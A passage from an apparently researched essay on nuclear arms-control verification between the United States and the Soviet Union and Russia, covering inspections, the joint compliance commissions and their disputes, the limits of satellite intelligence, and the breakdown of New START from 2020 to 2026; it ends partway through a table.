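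The inspectors measured the cover's length and its rigid rings, and the averages had to be within five percent of those from the demonstration. The Russians threaded a wire cable through every part of the rear frame so that nobody could take it apart unnoticed, and the inspectors sealed the ends. The Russians also tied a cord around one of the frame's spokes. The cord's sealed ends hung outside the cover, so that during their 15 minutes the inspectors could tell that the hidden frame was the one they had examined. Afterwards they checked the cable, the cord and the seals.

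The inspectors wrote an asterisk in their reports instead of a plain answer, with a note that they had "indirectly confirmed" the limit. They had inferred from the cover that there could be no more reentry vehicles than permitted, without counting them individually.

The two sides settled the SS-25 dispute in May 2007, more than 12 years after the treaty took effect. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for verification, as saying that the dispute over reentry vehicles had been resolved and that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. The State Department had already concluded in 2005 that Russia was within the treaty's central limits. The department must have relied on more than the inspectors' view of the covers, and flight-test data probably helped.

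An indirect check was enough for START I because inspectors only had to rule out extra warheads. New START required them to confirm the exact number, which they could not do if covers hid it. The treaty defined the permitted covers in advance and required the host to demonstrate each hard or combined cover at the first inspection that used it.

### What ten counts could catch

Each visit checked only one missile, so the inspectors depended on sampling. If a share *f* of a country's missiles carry more warheads than declared, and the inspectors choose each missile independently and at random, their probability of finding at least one such missile in *n* inspections is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

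With ten checks a year, this gives:

| Share of missiles overloaded | Caught within one year | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles, declares exactly the limit of 1,550 warheads, and hides three extra warheads on each missile it overloads. Overloading 20 percent of the missiles would add 240 warheads, putting the country more than 15 percent over the limit, and would probably be detected within a year. Overloading 2 percent would add 24 warheads and would probably go undetected for at least three years.

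This is a good result for a government that wants to detect violations large enough to matter, which is how the Congressional Research Service describes the American standard, but a poor one for a government that wants to catch every breach. Still, finding one overloaded missile would show that the declaration was false, and an 18 percent chance of that each year is a large risk to take for 24 extra warheads when the cheating country already has more than 1,500.

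Concentrating the extra warheads at one base would make the cheating slightly more likely to be detected than spreading them out. Suppose the 400 missiles are spread evenly over ten bases and the inspectors visit each base once a year. If all eight overloaded missiles are at one base, the inspectors have an eight-in-forty chance, or 20 percent, of choosing one of them.

The real odds could be higher, because inspectors could use intelligence to choose a suspicious base, or lower, because visits to air bases reduced the number of missiles they checked and some missiles were always at sea. When a submarine carrying extra warheads returned to port, the navy would have to leave them aboard or unload them before inspectors named the base.

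The United States lost even this sample when inspections stopped in 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2023) reported that the State Department thought Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant.

### Warheads in storage

Neither START I nor New START limited the number of warheads in storage. If a crew took three warheads off a missile and put them in a bunker, the country's total under New START fell by three, though it still had the same number of warheads. The country could put them back later if it declared the change and stayed within the limit.

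Inspectors had no right to count warheads stored in bunkers. START I's data inspections at bases for rail-mobile missiles excluded buildings that stored reentry vehicles. New START assigned one warhead to each bomber and did not otherwise count the bombs and cruise missiles stored nearby.

Counting stored warheads would have been harder. On a deployed missile, inspectors knew where to look and had a declared number to check, and the missile could carry only a limited number of warheads. A bunker might hold any number, and an undeclared bunker would be harder to find than a silo. Inspectors would also have had to tell real warheads from dummies, especially if a treaty required dismantling them, and that would have taken the close examination that both countries had avoided. The United States wanted later talks to cover stored warheads and shorter-range nuclear weapons, but New START expired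 with no treaty limiting stored warheads.

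## The commissions that settled routine compliance questions

Each of the main treaties had a joint commission, and the United States and Russia used one to settle their dispute over reentry vehicle covers under START I. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, says in Dumbacher's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that disagreements are inevitable no matter how hard negotiators try to write down every detail.

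Some questions came from vague wording. The SALT I Interim Agreement barred both sides from turning silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the United States announced its own definition. The Soviet Union then built the SS-19, which was heavy by that definition. The Soviets had not accepted the definition, so they had not broken the agreement.

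Inspection equipment also raised questions. New START inspectors used neutron detectors, and in 2017 the two governments had to agree that any detector that could measure other kinds of radiation would leave the country.

The evidence was sometimes misleading. In 1973 the United States spotted new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have been a violation if meant for missiles. The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and American analysts eventually agreed, according to a State Department account in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

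### Four commissions

All four commissions met in private to discuss compliance and work out practical details. The START I and New START commissions also considered how their treaties applied to new kinds of weapons.

| Commission | Treaty | Meetings | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | SALT I agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | At least twice a year, and at either side's request | Procedures for dismantling weapons; it could also consider amendments |
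| Special Verification Commission | INF Treaty | At either side's request | Measures to make the treaty work better |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START I | At either side's request | Details in the protocols and annexes |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START | At least twice a year | Details in the protocol and annexes |

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that accusations took up only a small part of the commission's time and that most of its work concerned procedures.

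The Soviet Union could put more missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers. One of the commission's procedures specified how thoroughly to take the old launchers apart and gave the Soviets four months to do it from the start of a new submarine's sea trials. In early 1976 the Soviets missed the deadline for 41 launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could complain, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to start no more sea trials of such submarines until then.

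The INF Treaty's commission dealt with similar lapses. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reproduces an official list of Soviet violations. One was moving missiles on their launchers between sites, which the treaty did not allow. The Soviets had done this nearly 200 times and had notified the United States of these movements. They changed the practice after discussions in the commission.

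START I's commission produced a series of numbered agreements, and the Defense Department lists their titles up to number 55. The agreements cover matters as small as the maximum weight of inspectors' equipment and supplies. Number 43 dealt with the overlap of INF and START I monitoring at Votkinsk. Number 51 removed a facility at Bershet' from the list of suspect sites. The department's website leaves out number 3, a confidential set of corrections to map coordinates.

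New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission continued this kind of work. Its *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate its machines for playing telemetry tapes. A later agreement moved the cut-off date for a regular data exchange from the end of February 2018 to 5 February, the day the treaty's limits took effect, so that the declarations would show whether each side had met the limits on time.

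The commissions could make such changes without a new treaty because the changes did not alter either side's basic rights or obligations. Larger changes needed ratification. In September 1997 the Standing Consultative Commission reached agreements on missile defence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Russian parliament decided in 2000 that START II, signed in 1993, could not take effect until the United States had ratified these agreements. The United States never ratified them, and START II never entered into force.

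### Shelters over Minuteman silos

The United States had long put small shelters over its Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather during construction. From 1973, while modernizing the missiles and strengthening the silos, it used much larger shelters of about 250 square metres. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

The Soviet Union objected that the American shelters were deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement banned. The Americans replied that the shelters were only for bad weather. Both descriptions could be true, since a shelter put up against snow also blocks a satellite's view while crews work on the missile. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, considered this the only legitimate complaint the Soviets made under SALT I.

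In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, while maintaining that it had always complied. The Soviets said that the smaller shelters still interfered with verification. In the SALT II talks in November 1978, they objected more specifically that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the MIRVed Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the negotiators wrote a ban on such shelters into SALT II.

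The commission thus got the Soviets only half of what they wanted, and the rest came from negotiators who needed to finish a treaty. But neither government had to admit a violation. Similarly, the Soviets insisted that the rules did not apply to a large net they had spread over a silo at a test range, but later took it down.

### The RS-24 and the red box

START I prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required new types to differ substantially from old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead SS-27 with multiple warheads and declared this version a new missile, the RS-24. According to Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, the two missiles were essentially identical.

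Inspectors normally distinguished one type from another by visible differences in design, but here there were none. The commission therefore agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or in a similar way, and attach a removable red section to the front of the missile's canister. A joint statement of 5 December 2007 recorded the arrangement.

Podvig and Woolf write that the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of additional warheads. The United States apparently made a political decision not to pursue the issue. The claim of military significance seems overstated for START I, since Russia planned to deploy the missile only after that treaty expired. The red box let inspectors identify the missile and let both governments avoid a dispute that neither wanted, but it did not make the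 RS-24 a new design.

### Converted Trident launchers and B-52 bombers

Under New START, a country could remove a launcher or bomber from its total by converting it so that it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The United States did this with some of its Trident II submarine launch tubes and B-52H bombers.

*U.S., Russia Meet New START Limits* (Fedasiuk, 2018) reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry complained on 5 February 2018 that it could not confirm that these conversions had worked. The ministry also accused the United States of "arbitrarily" relabelling some missile silos as training facilities. The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit, so it was over the limit if Russia was right about even one launcher or bomber.

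It was reasonable to raise the question in the commission, and the United States had similar concerns about Russia. Annual compliance reports, such as the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), had to list any Russian conversion procedure that remained ambiguous after a demonstration in the commission.

The dispute soon became part of the debate over extending the treaty. In July 2018 Putin gave President Donald Trump a document proposing to extend the treaty once the two sides had resolved the existing problems. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said in March 2019 that Russia would not discuss an extension until the United States dealt with the conversions. Russia nevertheless agreed to a five-year extension in 2021, with the dispute still unresolved. The commission might have discussed it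 again at a meeting planned for November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting.

Later events gave some support to the Russian worry. Dumbacher reports that Congress has set aside $62 million to reopen closed missile tubes on American submarines now that the treaty has expired. This suggests that the United States could reverse the conversions, though it does not prove that the United States broke New START, which limited launchers only while it was in force. Russia could not have learned from a satellite or a single inspection how quickly the conversions could be reversed.

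### Political will

In a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Podvig and Woolf concluded that success depended mainly on whether both governments were committed to arms control, and less on technical methods. The RS-24 is one of their three cases.

In 1983, the United States raised the early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in the Standing Consultative Commission because the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward. The commission could not settle the matter. Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar only in 1989, after American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate was unlikely to approve START otherwise.

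The third case, Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, was a failure. The United States first complained about the missile in 2013, but the INF Treaty's commission did not meet about it until late 2016, and Washington did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit a violation before discussing how to correct it. Russia denied the accusation and said it had seen no evidence.

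Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian researcher, accepted the study's main conclusions but thought it left out too much of the Russian side. In *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, he pointed out that Russia had complained about American target missiles in 1999 and armed drones soon afterwards, long before the 9M729 dispute. Russia raised the drones issue in the INF commission, which then did not meet between 2003 and 2016. Moscow blamed this on American unwillingness to address its concerns. Stefanovich added that the Soviet Union had given up its Siberian radar largely to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

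A commission can fall out of use before the dispute that ends its treaty. By 2013 the two governments had not used the INF commission for ten years, and many of the people who knew how to work in it had presumably moved on.

The UNIDIR conclusion is persuasive but partly circular, because once governments have settled a dispute, it is easy to say they had the will to do so. The Trident case is a useful test because both governments wanted to keep New START, and extended it, but still did not settle the question. They evidently valued the treaty enough to tolerate the disagreement.

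Some disputes were also easier to settle for technical reasons. The Soviets could see from space whether the United States had removed the Minuteman shelters. In the 9M729 dispute, the two sides never agreed on the basic facts, including which missile Russia had tested from a fixed launcher. Podvig and Woolf consider an agreed set of facts important, and the United States made it harder to reach one by withholding evidence.

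### Did secrecy hide violations?

The Standing Consultative Commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. In the 1979 hearing, Buchheim and Graybeal defended this rule. Buchheim said the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but objected to such language in public. Privacy also let either side ask about something ambiguous without newspapers calling it a violation. Graybeal added that the Soviets should not learn how much American intelligence could detect, because their uncertainty helped deter cheating.

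The senators were less comfortable. Edmund Muskie observed that people tend to believe a specific charge if they hear only a general denial. The columnist Jack Anderson had just made such a charge, writing that the Soviets had exceeded their limit on submarine missiles and lied about scrapping the old launchers. A CIA official told the committee that there was no evidence the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed, although they had been late in dismantling old ones. But he was speaking in a closed session, and the dismantling rules were secret at Soviet request.

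John Glenn worried instead that an administration that had spent months selling SALT II to the public would be reluctant to report violations soon afterwards. Graybeal replied that an unanswered question would fester and undermine the treaty, so its supporters had the most reason to raise it. This did not fully answer Glenn, because congressional committees learned what the commission had agreed but did not receive minutes of the meetings where American officials discussed which questions to raise. If those officials had decided not to pursue an issue, as the United States later did with the RS-24, Congress might not have found out.

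The record does not show that the commission hid serious violations under SALT I. In February 1978 the State Department published an account of the disputes, including the late dismantling, and in July 1979 it published a fuller one. The Soviets objected to the first account, but the commission kept meeting.

Public accusations may have done more damage in the next few years. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that growing press charges of Soviet cheating made useful discussion in the commission harder between 1981 and 1985. The Reagan administration was also playing down the commission's role at the time, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

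The two governments later published most of the agreements reached by START I's commission but kept its discussions private. This answered part of the senators' complaint, since outsiders could read the new rules, though they still could not see which questions a government had chosen not to raise.

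## What inspectors learned that satellites had not shown

American inspectors worked in the Soviet Union and then Russia from 1988 to 2020, apart from the gap between START I and New START. As far as the public knows, they never found a hidden missile. Supporters can say inspection deterred cheating, and critics can reply that nobody would hide a missile where inspectors would look. Since counting discoveries cannot settle this argument, a better test is whether inspectors learned things the United States could not have found out from a distance.

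### The case against relying on inspectors

Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the Soviets had mostly kept their treaties, but he called on-site inspection "oversold" in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, in January 1988, as the Senate prepared to consider the INF Treaty. Reagan had spent years telling Americans that earlier treaties were unverifiable, so he needed inspectors to make his own treaty look better. Halsted expected satellites and electronic eavesdropping to matter more than inspectors, because they would still supply the suspicions that inspectors went to check. He added that Gerard Smith, who negotiated the ABM Treaty, had testified that he would choose national technical means over inspection if he had to pick one.

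Halsted also doubted that a clean inspection would reassure anyone. If satellites raised a suspicion and inspectors then found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence.

A clean inspection should reassure officials more when inspectors were more likely to find any violation. Suppose American officials see a 20 percent chance that a base is hiding a missile. If inspectors would find it half the time, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 11 percent. If the host can usually clear the site first, so that inspectors would find it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. A clean visit may therefore be very weak evidence of compliance, but it should not make officials more suspicious unless the host obstructed it. Halsted may still have been right about how officials who were already suspicious would react.

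Joseph Douglass, a national security consultant, attacked the treaty in Reason's *Trust But Verify*. He argued that the Soviets could build missiles in factories that inspectors could not visit, or deploy them in areas the treaty did not list. He expected them to cheat because he thought they always had. Halsted thought they had no reason to do so, since the permitted SS-25 could hit every target the SS-20 could.

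### How many SS-20s?

Intelligence agencies could not agree on how many SS-20s there were, but both men assumed that inspectors would add little to what the agencies could find out from outside.

Satellites could photograph the sheds that housed the launchers, and the Defense Department put the number of launchers at 441. The number of missiles depended on how many reloads the Soviets had built. Reason reported that some agencies assumed one missile per launcher and others as many as five, which would mean a total between 441 and 2,205.

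The dispute became public in early 1988. The New York City Tribune, relying on unnamed officials, gave the competing figures in an article that survives among the press clippings in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988):

| Source | Number of SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
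| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, January 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1,000–1,200 |

The DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence service, apparently allowed for one reload missile per launcher and added 200 to 300 missiles in storage. According to the Tribune, this estimate was embarrassing for an administration trying to get its treaty through the Senate, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the agency's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower it. Perroots refused because he had no new intelligence to justify a change. Senator Helms was meanwhile accusing the Soviets of hiding between 165 and 300 SS-20s.

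The CIA and the State Department raised their estimate of Soviet missiles before any inspector had left for Moscow, because the Soviet declaration was higher than they had expected. This was sensible, since a government planning to hide missiles was unlikely to declare more than its opponent had counted. But the new estimate was based partly on the declaration, so it could do little to confirm that the declaration was accurate.

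The inspections then confirmed what was at the declared sites. Reloads were most likely to be in storage, and the baseline visits included 19 missile and launcher storage sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By Harahan's count, the Soviets eventually destroyed 654 SS-20s, close to the 650 they had declared.

None of this refuted the DIA's high estimate. If the estimate was right, the Soviets had another 350 to 550 missiles in places inspectors had no right to search. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Flawed, Former Pentagon Aides Say* had reported former Pentagon officials' warning that the Soviets might hide some missiles before monitoring began. The best evidence against the estimate came after the Soviet Union broke up, when, as far as the public knows, no secret stock of SS-20s turned up in any of its successor states.

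The administration told Helms that a hidden force would not matter much. Carlucci said the Soviets could not test such missiles, which would soon become unreliable. Nitze added that the United States would notice if the Soviets trained crews or maintained the bases the missiles needed.

### What only a visit could show

Douglass complained that "we have never seen an SS-20", only canisters that Americans thought contained missiles. He wondered whether the SS-20 was a sham, or a disguised intercontinental missile. The Soviets had encoded the missile's test data and flown many tests at night, so estimates of its range went as high as 6,000 kilometres.

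Inspectors could answer this within weeks of starting work, by measuring and weighing the two stages of an SS-20 outside its canister. At the first elimination, the Soviets had opened both ends of the canisters, and Lajoie reported that his team had complete access to the missiles. This contradicted another of Douglass's claims, that inspectors would not be able to look inside the canisters of missiles due for destruction.

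The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) gave a fuller account of what remote intelligence could and could not do. It found that, even without inspectors, the United States could count large objects (silo-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers) with "virtual certainty".

US intelligence did much less well at counting the warheads on each missile. In September 1990 the Soviet Union had declared that its deployed SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried three reentry vehicles each, and the CIA's director, Robert Gates, acknowledged that his analysts could not tell whether this was true. The committee thought that ten warhead inspections a year would help over time, at least with missiles in silos.

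Stored missiles were another weak point. Gates could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for non-deployed missiles. He judged only that the Soviets had no large programme to hide several hundred or more. START I allowed each side 250 non-deployed mobile missiles, so the uncertainty was about as large as the limit.

The table separates what inspectors merely confirmed from what they alone could see:

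| Question | From outside the country | On site |
|---|---|---|
| How many silos, submarine missiles and bombers are there? | Counted very reliably | Confirmed |
| How big is a missile? | Estimated | Measured |
| Is there a missile in this closed canister? | Inferred | Seen, where the treaty allowed inspectors to open it |
| Which missile is this? | Usually unknown | Read from its serial number |
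| How many warheads does this missile carry? | Not reliably known | A maximum under START I, an exact count under New START |
| How many spare missiles are at this depot? | Uncertain | Counted |
| Are there missiles at undeclared places? | Sometimes detected | No access |

American negotiators had wanted resident monitors at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors to help detect undeclared missiles, because a secret assembly line would still need motors. The Soviets resisted, and the United States dropped the demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief American negotiator admitted to the committee that this left less confidence about undeclared missiles.

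The senators accepted the remaining uncertainty largely because the Soviet Union no longer existed. They wrote that the same gaps would have worried them much more had it still been united and aggressive. This supports part of Halsted's argument, since some of the confidence that people credited to verification came from a low motive to cheat.

### Routines and people

Inspections and data exchanges also gave each side information beyond what it needed to verify the treaty limits. START I's verification rules produced enough detail to improve each country's general understanding of the other's forces, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, expected that under New START the United States would learn the deployment and maintenance routine of each Russian missile and bomber.

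Serial numbers let analysts follow individual missiles. A missile might be recorded at its base in March, at a repair plant in June and back at the base in September. After a few dozen such records, an analyst knows how often missiles of that type need repair and how long they are usually away. A missile that stays away for a year then stands out, though a satellite might show nothing unusual.

Inspectors also learned something of Soviet soldiers' attitudes to the treaty. Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist, took part in 34 INF inspections. In an interview reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, she recalled that some soldiers were sad to destroy equipment they had looked after so carefully, but that none seemed to think the treaty a mistake. Although they had reason to be tactful with an American officer, their reactions were evidence about whether the army would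 carry out the treaty willingly, which a satellite could not have collected.

The value of all this is hard to judge from outside. Senator Richard Lugar said in 2009 that the United States was "far safer" because of 600 START inspections, but he was arguing for a new treaty and gave no examples of what inspectors had found.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

In October 1989 the Soviet Union announced that it had destroyed all its SS-23 missiles, and American inspectors had watched the destruction. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany also had some. Washington asked Moscow about them after an East German news report, according to The Roanoke Times (1990), and Soviet officials confirmed that they had sent SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

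In *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, treated this as proof that verification was failing. He pointed out that the Soviets had declared 200 SS-23s when they signed the treaty and 239 when it took effect, and had left out the allied missiles both times. Local officials first suggested that there might be as many as 100 allied missiles, and later fewer than 50.

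The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty, to countries that were not parties to it. The United States accused it of negotiating in bad faith, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet argument was legally defensible if the dates were right, but American negotiators would have wanted to know about the transfers.

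INF inspectors could not have found these missiles because they visited Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia but had no right to enter bases of the East German or Czechoslovak army. Even a correct count of the SS-23s on the Soviet list would not have revealed the ones missing from it.

The INF data listed only the missiles the Soviet Union still had. The Americans might have discovered the gap if the treaty had also required the Soviets to declare how many SS-23s they had ever built, and had let inspectors check the records of the Votkinsk factory that assembled them. The Americans could then have subtracted the missiles used in tests and asked where the rest had gone.

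The case weakens the argument for remote intelligence at least as much as the argument for inspection. Hyde wrote that the United States had "no inkling" of the missiles until the East Europeans disclosed them. A 1988 Pentagon publication had mentioned only "over 75" SS-23s, less than a third of the number the Soviets declared. Satellites and eavesdropping had missed the transfers as completely as the inspectors had. The United States learned of the transfers because the communist governments in East Germany and Czechoslovakia had fallen and their successors were willing to disclose them.

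### The 9M729

Remote intelligence did much better with Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. The United States has not fully explained how it detected the missile, but INF inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors cannot have found it. Press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) date the first American concerns to 2008. By 2018 the United States had given Russia the coordinates of test flights and the names of the companies that built the missile and its launcher. American officials also had some idea of the production rate, and suspected in 2016 that deployment was near because Russia was making more missiles than its tests required.

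This is strong evidence for Halsted's view that verification depends mainly on technical intelligence. But it also shows a limit of that intelligence. Russia denied that the missile had ever flown to a banned range, and the United States could not prove otherwise without revealing more about its sources.

Darya Dolzikova of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argued in *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* that an early inspection would have left Moscow little room for denial. It would also have produced evidence that the United States could discuss openly, since the Russians would have been present when inspectors collected it.

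The INF inspections would have been of limited use even if they had continued. American inspectors might have been able to visit the Kapustin Yar test range, where one brigade had the new missile, because the Soviets had listed a site there under the treaty. But inspectors could not have told a cruise missile's range from the outside of its canister.

An exhibition of the missile would have been more useful. A January 2018 article in The Moscow Times proposed that experts examine features that determine range, such as the size of the fuel tank, while Russia protected unrelated secrets. The experts would have needed to choose the missile themselves, as the American measuring team did in 1988, because Russia could otherwise have shown them one with a smaller tank.

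Dolzikova doubted that even this would have worked if Russia had already decided to keep the missile, since it could have disguised the evidence or refused access, though a refusal would at least have been public. The satellites had given Washington good reason to suspect a violation, but they could not force Russia to either open a canister or openly refuse.

### Declarations, inspections and satellites together

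In early 1987 American estimates of the SS-20 force could vary by hundreds, and there was no official Soviet figure to check. The memorandum of understanding supplied one for every declared base.

Inspectors checked the exchanged data one base at a time. Their measurements presumably also helped analysts recognize the same equipment in photographs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought START's verification rules might even save money on intelligence systems if Russia obeyed them.

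Satellites still had to cover everywhere else, and there they were worst at finding small mobile missiles. The Tribune reported in 1988 that, according to most internal American assessments, there was very little chance of finding mobile missiles that the Soviets wanted to conceal. Declarations and inspections did not greatly improve that chance, but they made a hidden missile harder to use.

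## 2020 to 2026: inspections stop and New START ends

On 25 February 2020 Russia notified the United States for the last time that it was sending an inspection team, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In March the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The rest of the regime kept working for almost three years. By 1 February 2023 the two sides had exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to the American Society of International Law's *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). That is about 5,600 more than at the start of the pandemic, an average of more than five a day.

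The first Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China and did not agree to extend New START. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, President Joe Biden and Putin extended it by five years (Liang and Kimball 2026, *New START on the Brink*). The treaty allowed only one extension, so the two governments would need a new arrangement after February 2026.

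The next data exchange showed that Russia had over 100 more deployed warheads than a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year*. Russia was still within the treaty's limit, but the United States knew of the increase only from Russia's declaration, which American inspectors could no longer check.

### Russia refuses inspections

From mid-2021 the two governments discussed how to restart inspections, without success. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States decided not to renew the pause. On 8 August it told Russia it intended to send a team. Within a day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection.

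Russia gave practical reasons. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and restricted visas, so Russia argued that its inspectors could not reach the United States, although American inspectors could still come to Russia. It also said that the two sides had not finished the health rules for inspections.

American officials replied that Russian inspectors had visas, that their aircraft had usable routes and that they could also take commercial flights. They also said the exemption clause covered specific problems at a specific facility, not a whole country. The airspace closures were real, but Russia never tested the American assurances by naming a team. If travel had been the main obstacle, Russia could have asked for a visit and publicized any refusal.

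The treaty's implementation commission was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, for the first time in a year, with inspections on the agenda. Russia called off the session the day before. According to the Arms Control Association, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov cited technical disputes and the war, and said that it was "not a cancellation, but a postponement". The treaty required a session within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia would not set a new date.

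### The suspension

On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. It found that Russia had refused inspections and missed the commission session, but did not accuse it of exceeding the limits. *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (Korda 2023) explains that "noncompliance" is a milder finding than "violation" or "material breach", and often leaves a clear way to return to compliance. Russia could do so by letting inspectors in and attending a commission session.

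The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) answered on 8 February that any concession would be "unjustified, untimely and inappropriate" until Washington gave up its hostile policy. The ministry thus came close to admitting that flights and visas were not the main problem.

On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, though not withdrawing from it. To resume, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks, according to Bugos (2023), in *Russia Suspends New START*. Russian officials gave four main reasons:

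- The United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", which the Foreign Ministry called a fundamental change of circumstances since 2010.
- The United States had helped Ukraine to attack air bases that Russia had declared under the treaty.
- The treaty did not count British and French nuclear weapons.
- The United States was in "material breach" because Russia could not confirm the conversion of 56 Trident launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers.

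The dispute over conversions was years old and had not stopped Russia from extending the treaty in 2021. The attacks were a more serious reason, since few governments would want to show foreign officers around a base under fire, but they came four months after Russia had closed its bases to inspectors. Wan's *Nuclear arms control involving China, Russia and the United States* dates the strikes, on the Engels and Dyagilevo air bases, to December 2022.

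The most convincing explanation for Russia's suspension of the treaty is political. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, quotes the researcher Andrey Baklitskiy, who wrote that Russia suspended it "because relations are bad". Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought that Moscow was probably using the treaty as leverage against American support for Ukraine.

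### Which checks stopped, and when

New START had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the Russian move legally invalid. It responded with *countermeasures* rather than suspending the treaty itself. International law lets a country take such steps to bring another back into compliance, as long as they are proportionate and reversible.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
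| Inspections | Agreed to the pause of March 2020; refused from August 2022 | Agreed to the pause; offered to host from June 2022; revoked Russian inspectors' visas on 1 June 2023 |
| Commission | Called off the November 2022 session and refused later ones | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023 |
| Notifications | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Six-monthly data | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from 30 March 2023 |
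| Telemetry | Refused to meet to agree on which launches to share | Announced on 1 June 2023 that it would share none |
| Notices of missile launches | Continued | Continued |
| Numerical limits | Promised to observe them | Promised to observe them |

For three months in 2023 the United States sent notifications to Russia and received none, and then it stopped sending them. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan explained the change in June by saying that Russia should not benefit from a treaty it refused to abide by. The United States had published its totals in May, including 1,419 deployed warheads, but it did not release most of the data it was withholding from Russia.

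The launch notices continued because they came under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States also kept giving notice of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. These notices were more likely to continue than the rest because they also help the sender. A country that announces a missile test reduces the risk that the other side will mistake it for an attack.

### What the United States could still tell

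The State Department continued to report to Congress on Russian compliance, but its conclusions about the warhead limit grew weaker each year.

The US State Department judged that Russia was likely under the limit at the end of 2022, but without inspections it had "less confidence" in Russia's declarations. In a later assessment, as of 1 July 2023, it found no significant activity above the limits but warned that its confidence would "diminish over time", according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance between*. The Arms Control Association reported the department's conclusion that Russia had likely not exceeded the warhead limit in 2023.

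The US State Department gave a weaker assurance for 2024. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), it judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It still had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, and it did not think that Russian non-compliance threatened American security.

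The department said it had doubts because the checks had stopped and Russia had been very close to the limit when it last declared its forces. This does not mean that American intelligence had seen Russia adding warheads.

| | Russia, 1 September 2022 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
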